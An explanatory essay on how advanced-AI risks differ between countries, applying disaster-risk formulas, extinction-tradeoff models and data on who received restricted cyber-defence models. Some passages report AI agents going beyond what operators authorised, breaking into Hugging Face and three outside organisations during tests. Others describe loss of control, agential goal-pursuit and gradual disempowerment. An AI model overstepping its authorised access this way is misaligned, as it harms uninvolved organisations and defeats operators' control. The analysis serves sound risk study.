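# How the risks of advanced AI differ across countries and groups, and who controls them

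## What does it mean for the risk from advanced AI to fall unevenly?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, such as analysis, planning and programming. Researchers and governments worry that it could cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or systems that nobody can stop. That risk falls unevenly when some countries or groups are more likely to be harmed than others, or would suffer more from the same event. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that the debate about advanced AI has often assumed that its social impact is the same for every population. Comparing populations requires a rough idea of how capable AI already is and some terms mostly from the study of floods and earthquakes.

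### How close current systems are

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Advanced AI has to do so only on "most" of them, which is a slightly lower bar. Older papers use "high-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing as advanced AI.

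Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, described the abilities of AI systems as "jagged". Leading systems passed licensing exams in law and medicine but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long task. AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

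Newer models have moved well past that, though their abilities are still uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) compared the latest models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. This ranking compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how far the best one is from a skilled person. Noam Brown claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence, but even he, an employee of OpenAI, says this only of "some domains". The commentator thezvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted. The best current systems therefore probably match or beat experts in parts of cognitive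 work, but nobody cited here shows that they do so in most of it.

A system can be dangerous well before it meets the full definition, because one strong skill may be enough. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a November 2026 news report, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A list of such flaws can help defenders repair the browser or attackers break into it. OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

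### Four classes of risk

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, accidents, agential risk and structural risk.

Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, such as a faster cyberattack or a forged video. Accidents are unintended failures that one could, in principle, blame on the system or its developer. Kilian and colleagues cite the Wall Street "flash crash" of 2010, when the market dropped 600 points in five minutes, as a precedent for how suddenly automated systems can fail.

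Agential risk comes from systems that pursue goals of their own, or pursue the goals people gave them in harmful ways. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that manages the power supply of two towns. Unless its designers rule it out, the system might meet its target by diverting power from a third town. That town would lose power even though it never used the system, nothing malfunctioned and nobody intended harm. There is some very small-scale experimental evidence for this kind of behaviour. When OpenAI had two teams of AI agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, the agents learned to hoard objects from the opposing team without being instructed to. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether far more capable systems would do the same outside a game.

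Structural risk is the possibility of harm from how AI changes competition, institutions and power, with no single actor or fault to blame. For example, if nuclear-armed states build AI into their command systems and supply chains, each may become less sure that its own deterrent, or its rival's, will work as expected. That uncertainty makes a crisis harder to manage, even if every system works as designed.

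The classes overlap and are not ranked by severity, so an accident can be far worse than an agential failure. Bengio and colleagues instead use three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions they include both unreliable answers and loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it). Separating the two helps show who is harmed. A medical chatbot that gives wrong advice harms the patients who rely on it, whereas a system that diverts power or money can harm people who have never heard of it. Their "systemic risks", which cover labour markets and human autonomy, come close to structural risk, though the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something else.

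Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use protects a country from many accidents, but much less from a foreign criminal with a capable model, and hardly at all from an arms race between larger powers.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity

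Disaster researchers distinguish an event from its effects on people. *Disaster Risk Management*, from the United Nations programme UN-SPIDER, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Cyclones and AI-aided cyberattacks both fit this definition. Every hazard has a location, strength, frequency and probability.

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which keeps the standard disaster-risk glossary, defines exposure in *Exposure* (2017) as the situation of people, buildings and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. This geographical definition suits floods better than AI, since a cyberattack spreads along networks largely regardless of distance. For AI, it is more useful to define exposure as the share of a population or economy that the hazard can reach.

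UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard. Expressed as a number, it is the share of people reached by the hazard who suffer serious harm. Bengio and colleagues, like computer security specialists generally, use the word for a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit, such as the 81 in Firefox. A country can run software full of such flaws and still have low vulnerability in the disaster sense if its hospitals and banks can work for a week without computers.

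That ability to keep going is called coping capacity. UNDRR's *Capacity* describes it as the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. Backups, hospitals, money and working institutions all count. PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, objects to treating capacity as simply the reverse of vulnerability, because this overlooks the capacities that poor and vulnerable people have. For instance, a clinic with frequent power cuts is fragile in most respects, but its staff may be better at working on paper than the staff of a modern hospital.

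PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* combines the parts by multiplication: risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The reason for multiplying is easiest to see at zero. A hazard that strikes where nobody is exposed creates no risk, as PreventionWeb's *Exposure* points out, however violent it is. If one added the parts instead, a typhoon over empty ocean would get a high score. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* is more cautious. It lists capacity as a fourth part and makes risk a "function" of all four, without fixing the form of that function. For a first comparison of countries the simple version will do, with coping capacity counted inside vulnerability:

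expected share harmed = probability × exposure × vulnerability

### One cyberattack, two countries

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each face a 10% chance per year of a major AI-aided cyberattack. Country A has put nearly everything online, so an attack would reach 80% of its people, but good backups would limit serious harm to 1% of those reached. In country B, an attack would reach 30% of people, but 10% of those reached would be seriously harmed because the country has few spare systems and little money for repairs.

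| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Exposure | 80% | 30% |
| Vulnerability | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the population harmed if an attack comes | 0.8% | 3% |
| Expected share harmed per year | 0.08% | 0.3% |

The less exposed country carries 3.75 times the risk of the other, so ranking the two by how digital they are would put them in the wrong order.

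By the same arithmetic, if better backups cut B's vulnerability from 10% to 5%, its expected share harmed would fall to 0.15%, still nearly double A's. B would have to cut its vulnerability to about 2.7% to match A. Halving exposure or the probability of an attack would help as much as halving vulnerability, but a country may have far less control over the probability, which depends on attackers and on whoever builds and guards the models.

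The weakest assumption here is that both countries have the same 10% yearly chance of attack. Unlike earthquakes, attackers choose their targets, and criminals might prefer A because there is more to steal or B because its defences are poor. The order of the two countries would reverse only if B were a much less attractive target, with a yearly chance of attack below about 2.7% while A's stayed at 10%. The multiplication also assumes that vulnerability is fixed, when it may rise with exposure. For example, a hospital that can handle a hundred extra patients may fail at a thousand.

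An expected share also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. B's expected share would still be 0.3% if its only risk were a 1% yearly chance of an event that seriously harmed 30% of its people. Disaster researchers call risk from rare, severe events intensive and risk from frequent, small ones extensive. Catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, is intensive. A government that prepares only for the average year will not be ready for such a catastrophe.

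A country like B is fairly realistic for ordinary disasters. PreventionWeb reports that the risk of death is closely tied to income and the quality of risk governance, and that low- and middle-income countries suffer the greatest losses relative to income. But vulnerability is not always the main driver of risk. In a drought analysis on the same page, the hazard itself was the main driver at every level of severity. Assessments of this kind start from records of past losses. No such records exist for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so figures for probability and vulnerability have to come from models, analogies and expert judgement.

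### Harm, relative harm and a smaller share of the gains

So far "harm" has meant absolute harm, a serious injury or loss that leaves people worse off than they would have been without AI. Both countries in the example suffer it, but B suffers more, so B is also worse off relative to A. Discussions of AI and inequality often shift between absolute harm and this relative disadvantage, or to the separate complaint that a country gets too little of the benefit.

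Suppose the average income is $1,000 in a poor country and $50,000 in a rich one. If advanced AI lowers the poor country's average to $950, the harm is absolute. If it raises the poor country's average by 5% and the rich country's by 50%, both averages rise, but the gap grows from 50-fold to about 71-fold. This is relative harm, and it can weaken the poor country's bargaining power or military security, for example. If both averages rise by 10%, the ratio stays the same, but the average person gains $100 in the poor country and $5,000 in the rich one. The poor country then receives a small share of the gains, but it suffers no absolute harm and doesn't fall further behind in proportion.

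A missed gain can turn into an absolute loss. Lechuga López and Lara describe people who are "economically invisible" because automated systems cannot reliably observe or check their identity, transactions or work. A street trader who deals in cash could be one of them. If lenders hand their decisions to AI and the system turns her down because she lacks records, she may have to do less business, which leaves her with even fewer records. She has missed a gain if she never had credit, but she has suffered an absolute loss if a human lender who knew her used to lend to her, even though no machine has taken over her work. Lechuga López and Lara call this exclusion, as distinct from replacement, and argue that it could come well before full automation.

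Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures for the Global South, their shorthand for regions in a weak position in the world economy. In the best, expert knowledge becomes cheap everywhere and location stops mattering. In the worst, rich economies no longer need the labour or markets of poorer regions and bypass them. They think the most plausible future lies between these, with present inequality deepening without any clear break. The mechanism of exclusion is believable, but the paper doesn't estimate how many people it would affect, and its ranking of the three futures is a judgement. They add that wealthy people in poor countries would probably stay connected to the AI economy. This limits any comparison by country, because the national average could look tolerable while the poorest lost ground. The formula can also be applied to groups within a country, and often should be.

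### Two senses of "differential risk"

The phrase "differential risk" can mean risk that differs between societies or groups. In the title of Kilian and colleagues' paper, it means risk that differs between possible AI futures, such as slow, widely shared progress and a sudden leap by a single laboratory. They asked experts in a survey how each development would affect "society and security" as a whole, but did not ask which countries would suffer.

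Suppose the cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening in a future where developers guard their strongest models well, and a 20% chance in a future with weaker safeguards. The expected share harmed is then twice as high in the second future, at 0.16% in A and 0.6% in B. This doubling is differential risk between futures. In either future, the expected share harmed is 3.75 times as high in B as in A, and that gap is differential risk between societies.

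Moving from one future to another can also widen the gap between A and B. If attackers in the less guarded future learned to destroy B's few backups, and B's vulnerability rose to 20%, its expected share harmed would reach 1.2%, or 7.5 times A's. A figure for the whole world would include the increase but not show where most of it fell. B would have good reason to care which future comes about, and its influence over that depends on control at three levels: people's control over AI systems, states' control over developers, and affected outsiders' control over both.

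## Would loss of control over advanced AI endanger every country alike?

If people lost control over advanced AI and this led to human extinction, people in every country would die. Most other outcomes would affect countries unevenly. A failure may hit only particular systems, and people could gradually lose more influence in some countries than in others. Even if every country faced the same chance of extinction, countries would have different reasons to accept or refuse the risk, because some have more to gain from AI than others.

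### Extinction

In the formula from the previous section, exposure and vulnerability to extinction are 100% everywhere, so the expected share of people harmed equals the probability of extinction. If that probability is 5%, a person in well-prepared country A and a person in fragile country B each have a 5% chance of dying, regardless of their country's backups, hospitals or money.

Experts disagree sharply about whether this could happen. They mostly debate superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, which is a stricter standard than "advanced AI". In a talk on the disagreement, Nielsen quotes Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who doesn't see how superintelligence could lead to extinction. Nielsen thinks the debate focuses too much on systems that escape control, because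 an obedient system could also help someone make a devastating weapon. He uses "existential risk" to include catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without ending the species.

An event that killed 90% of humanity might kill almost everyone in one country and half the people in another, depending partly on refuges and food supplies. The risk would be exactly equal across countries only if nobody survived.

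### Failures that stop somewhere

Some people can lose control while others keep it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a claim about control must always specify who has it and at what level. A hospital might lose control of its appointments, for example, and still treat every emergency. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone is enough, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause such a loss. In Kilian and colleagues' example of the diverted electricity, the third town loses control of its power supply while the two towns that use the AI system get what they wanted.

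The 2010 flash crash was a failure of this limited sort. According to *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), trading programs from many companies set it off by interacting with one another, and people then stepped in and reversed the damage. Investors anywhere in the world could have lost money, but it was up to American exchanges and regulators to fix the problem. A foreign pension fund that held American shares had no means of fixing it.

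More recent failures involve AI agents that went beyond what their operators had authorised. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), a harmful software package from one of those models ran on 15 systems.

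These incidents are poor evidence about extinction, but they show that a failed test can harm an organisation that had no part in it. National borders offer little protection against such failures, because developers in many countries use the same model libraries and software packages. A government can disconnect its own computers, but it usually can't switch off agents running in a data centre abroad. A country without a frontier developer therefore depends on foreign companies for part of its coping capacity.

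### Gradual disempowerment

People can also lose control of AI gradually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In one of its pathways, AI displaces so much human labour that people can't afford what they need to survive.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

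1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also have influence simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both sources of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
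4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich through automation can use its money to obtain laws that favour more automation.
6. If enough systems drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

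The influence people have because their government needs them matters most for comparing countries. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Rulers also have to worry that troops will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI can supply the revenue, do the paperwork and run the security forces, that reason and that worry largely disappear. Elections may continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

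Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may still live well, perhaps better than before. In the absolute case, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. "Relative" here means relative to AI systems, whereas in the previous section it meant relative to other countries.

Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which one turns into the other. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then software that replaces them, and those that keep human staff fall behind. Living standards rise in almost every country at first. But the automated companies increasingly trade among themselves, forming a "production web", until they need nothing from people. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are harmful, the companies supply so many basic needs that nobody can easily stop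 them. Farmland and drinking water begin to run out. In the best ending, people manage to shut the companies down, but decades of economic disruption and possibly famine follow. Countries with some working farms and factories outside the web would presumably cope better.

### Which states would go first?

If governments look after their citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes, the states that need these least would probably be the first to stop. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources such as oil, are a rough precedent. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, argues that states funded by taxes on AI capital would likewise lose their incentive to attend to citizens' needs.

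The precedent is weaker than the proposal suggests. The proposal describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, or of Oman. Saudi citizens have little say over their government, but many have benefited from public jobs and subsidies. That looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it is a democracy with a generous welfare state. Its democratic institutions were in place before the oil money arrived, which probably helped.

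The most exposed states are probably those whose governments already live on rents, such as oil income, and whose citizens can't vote them out. AI could let such a government do without the local officials, engineers and police it still needs. A democracy with large AI companies might become similarly exposed if taxes on those companies replaced taxes on wages, but its voters would start with more power to prevent this.

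Governments of poor countries without oil or an AI industry may need their people's taxes and work for longer, because they would get little revenue from AI. But people there could still lose influence over the foreign companies and governments on which their jobs and services depend. For example, striking or voting in her own country would give a factory worker little influence over an automated foreign company that no longer needs the factory.

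This order is only an inference from incentives. Many rentier states would have to buy their AI from abroad, and the seller could refuse or impose conditions. A government that no longer needed its citizens might also keep supporting them because that is cheaper than suppressing them, or because it cares about them.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as passive, though people have often resisted disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and rural workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win protection from AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also criticises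 Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse, when alarm about lost jobs could lead to laws that slow automation.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to think that late resistance would work. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it becomes less effective as AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-enhanced security forces to be able to hold off a later revolt. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when many people might not yet see the need for it.

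Jedlička's other main objection is that political systems differ. He thinks the European Union, with its labour protections and social security, might cope with job losses better than the United States, and that China's Communist Party could control how fast AI spreads. If he is right, people would lose influence at different speeds, and in some countries the process might stop or reverse. That would count against the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but support the idea that the risk is uneven.

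Competition could narrow these differences. In the production-web story, companies that insist on human workers can't match the prices of automated rivals, and a country that insists on them might similarly lose trade or military strength. Even where a state keeps control over AI, its people may have little control over the state. The Chinese Communist Party could restrain AI to protect its own power and leave citizens with no more influence than before.

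### What different countries would gamble

Even when everyone faces the same hazard, as with extinction, the stakes may differ. In the economics paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simple model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up"; they only illustrate the trade-off.

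He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. Using the AI makes sense because the gain is 10%. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. With a 2% yearly risk, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, so they should never begin.

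How soon they reach the stopping point depends on gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years. This multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so it is best to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

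Jones notes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. He doesn't work through an example with two societies, but his γ = 2 case provides the formula for one. Let c be average consumption, with today's US level as 1, and let death have a value of zero. The value of a year of life, in units of welfare, is then:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

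Now imagine that AI either doubles everyone's consumption at once or, with probability p, kills everyone. A society gains from this gamble on average if (1 − p) × u(after) is greater than u(before). The highest risk it should accept is therefore:

p = 1 − u(before) / u(after)

| | Consumption before | Consumption after | u(before) | u(after) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer society, consumption doubles | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.7% |
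| Poorer society, consumption doubles | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 40% |
| Poorer society, consumption rises by 10% | 0.25 | 0.275 | 3 | 3.36 | 10.8% |

If the extinction risk were 20%, people in both societies would be equally likely to die. Yet the poorer society should accept the gamble if its consumption would double, and the richer one should refuse.

The 40% figure is probably too high. At c = 0.25, a year of life is worth only three-quarters of a year's consumption under the formula. Jones cites an argument that this ratio shouldn't fall below one, since people would give up all their consumption to stay alive and consume. Below c = 1/7, or about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that life is worse than death, yet many people in low- and middle-income countries live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. The table's poorer society consumes about $10,000 per person, so it isn't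 among the poorest.

If γ is 1, this problem doesn't arise at c = 0.25, but the gap nearly vanishes, with the richer society accepting a risk of up to about 10% for a doubling of consumption and the poorer one up to about 13%. We can reasonably conclude that poorer people have more reason to gamble when they share fully in the gains, but we can't tell from the model how much more.

### Do the gains reach the poor?

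With a gain of only 10%, the poorer society's limit drops from 40% to about 11%. If its gain were below about 6.7%, it should accept less risk than a richer society whose consumption doubles. With no gain, it has no reason to accept any risk. So poverty is a reason for haste only if poor countries would receive a good part of the benefit, and gradual disempowerment is one reason they might not.

People might accept more risk for longer lives than for higher consumption. In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%.

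Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases most of his case on this kind of gain. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Launching it would then raise their average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

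In Bostrom's later models, which allow for safety research, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average because they die younger.

Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others. This matters less if the treatments are as good as he supposes, because even a small chance of getting them would then justify a large risk of extinction. By his simple arithmetic, a person with a 10% chance should accept a risk of up to 77%, and a person with a 1% chance should accept about 25%. This arithmetic gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Most people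 don't think that way, and some of his own models give distant years less weight. His case depends heavily on the prospect of enormously longer lives, for which there is no direct evidence.

### Do future generations count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He says in the forum version that he set aside an analysis that would also count possible future people, and might never write it. This is a large omission because, although a poor person alive today may have good reason to gamble on superintelligence, extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

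Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, however. Jones considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With γ = 2, giving much more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The result depends on whether AI would bring those medical gains, and on whether people could get them more safely by waiting.

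### May one society impose the risk on another?

These models find the best choice for a single decision-maker. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, a commentary on Jones, calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision "a big if". In practice, one company or state might launch a system that puts everyone at risk.

In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a poor society that went ahead would impose the gamble on a richer one that should refuse it. A rich society is more likely to impose the gamble on a poorer one, because few poor countries could build such a system. A richer society should accept a risk of up to 13% if AI would raise its consumption tenfold, while a poorer society whose consumption would rise by only 10% should accept no more than 10.8%. At a risk of 12%, the richer society would have reason to launch and the poorer one would have reason to object, but the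 objection would have no effect unless the poorer society had some control over the launch.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery doesn't fit this situation well, because a heart patient can refuse the operation but people in other countries can't opt out of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis doesn't by itself support particular policies. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development towards less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states, which would impose a risk on others too.

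In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, Haggstrom has fewer years left than most people, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be keener than most on an early launch. Instead, he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more influence over this than almost anyone else. His objection applies at least as strongly to people in countries with no say over Anthropic.

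Jones's approach also doesn't account for who would die in a smaller catastrophe. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. In the second case, that is true only if everyone is equally likely to be among the victims. If the victims were the entire population of a few vulnerable countries, people there would face certain death and everyone else would be safe.

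## Which countries are most exposed to AI-aided cyberattacks, epidemics and war?

No country is the most exposed to all three hazards. Hackers have more reason to attack the United States than Somalia, but Somalia has far fewer backup resources when something fails. Judgments about which countries are most exposed to AI-aided disasters are mostly inferences from disasters in which AI played little or no part.

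### Cyberattacks

AI can now do much of the work of breaking into a network. Britain's AI Security Institute tested AI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

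AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so these results don't show what users could do with the public versions. Good defences also work against some attacks. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor its specialised cyber version got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

A cyberattack harms people mainly by stopping services they rely on. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, shutting down the country's tax and customs systems for weeks. The president declared a national emergency. At the end of May a second attack forced the public health service to take its computers offline, and many patients missed appointments.

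Exposure is generally higher in rich countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. If internet use were a good measure of exposure and attacks were equally likely everywhere, a low-income country would be at greater risk than a high-income one only if it were more than about four times as vulnerable.

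Internet use can be a misleading measure of exposure to cyberattacks, though. A World Bank survey in 2017 found that about 73% of Somalis over 16 used mobile money, in a country where few people were online. An attack on one telephone company could leave many of them unable to buy food.

The difference in vulnerability could easily be more than fourfold, because recovery takes money and skilled staff. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and wiped the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Only one copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network survived, in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Maersk then rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, which few governments of low-income countries could do.

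Comparable figures on recovery times are scarce. The ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* scores 194 countries on their laws, technical teams, organisation, training and cooperation. Its top tier of 46 countries includes Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania as well as the United States, so a poor country can prepare. But the index mostly counts measures that governments report and doesn't test whether a hospital could restore its records.

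Attackers also target some countries more than others. Microsoft reported that about a quarter of its customers affected by cyber activity in the first half of 2025 were in the United States, though this partly reflects where Microsoft has customers. Both war and wealth affect which countries are attacked. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector.

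### Who got the strongest defensive models?

Defenders can reduce a country's vulnerability by finding flaws before attackers do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to the best models for this because the same skills help attackers.

In April, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, most of them American, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the countries, but Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* relays a list of 14 from the Financial Times. That list rests on one unnamed source, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India is the only country on the list outside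 the World Bank's high-income group.

This access soon proved insecure for foreign defenders. In mid-June a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos-class models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The order also led to a lawsuit against the US government (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*). When the US partly reversed the order on 26 June, more than 100 "trusted" US organisations got Mythos 5 first (*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access*, 2026).

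According to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with vetted members of its Daybreak security programme. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Riley describes its users as a select group of approved customers but doesn't name their countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA and several European governments among the defenders with access to its cyber models or to Daybreak. It doesn't specify which of them have GPT-6 Cyber or the less restricted form of Astra.

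| Defenders | Claude Mythos | OpenAI's cyber models or Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the first 50 or so partners in April; more than 100 organisations readmitted in late June | Yes |
| France, Germany | Some organisations from June | National cyber agencies; version not stated |
| Australia, Belgium, Canada, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Some organisations from June | Not named |
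| NATO and ENISA | From June; ENISA cut off the same month | Yes; version not stated |
| Poland, Ukraine | Not named | Yes; version not stated |
| All of Africa and Latin America | No country named | No country named |

A country missing from these lists may still have had access. Britain isn't on the Financial Times list, but its AI Security Institute tested Astra with the safeguards off. Neither company offers its models in China or Russia, so defenders there were certainly outside the official programmes. For most other countries, no admission was publicly announced, but some may have been admitted anyway.

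The rules became more open in October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), access depends on the applicant's work and security rather than on a list of approved countries. Even an individual researcher can apply for the lowest level, with a paid plan and an identity check. A government team that wants to test its own defences by simulating attacks needs background checks, managed devices and evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews each applicant for the highest level together with the US government, so the US government has some influence over who may use the model to test another country's power grid.

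OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, monitoring and, for individuals, physical security keys. These conditions are reasonable protections against misuse, but they probably favour organisations that already have good security. Price could widen the gap. US federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee and half the normal usage charge under the agreement in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, but it is for open-source developers, not poor governments.

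### Does access make a country safer?

What a model will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by the ordinary version. With the lowest level of special access, 4 attempts succeeded, and with the middle level, 34 did.

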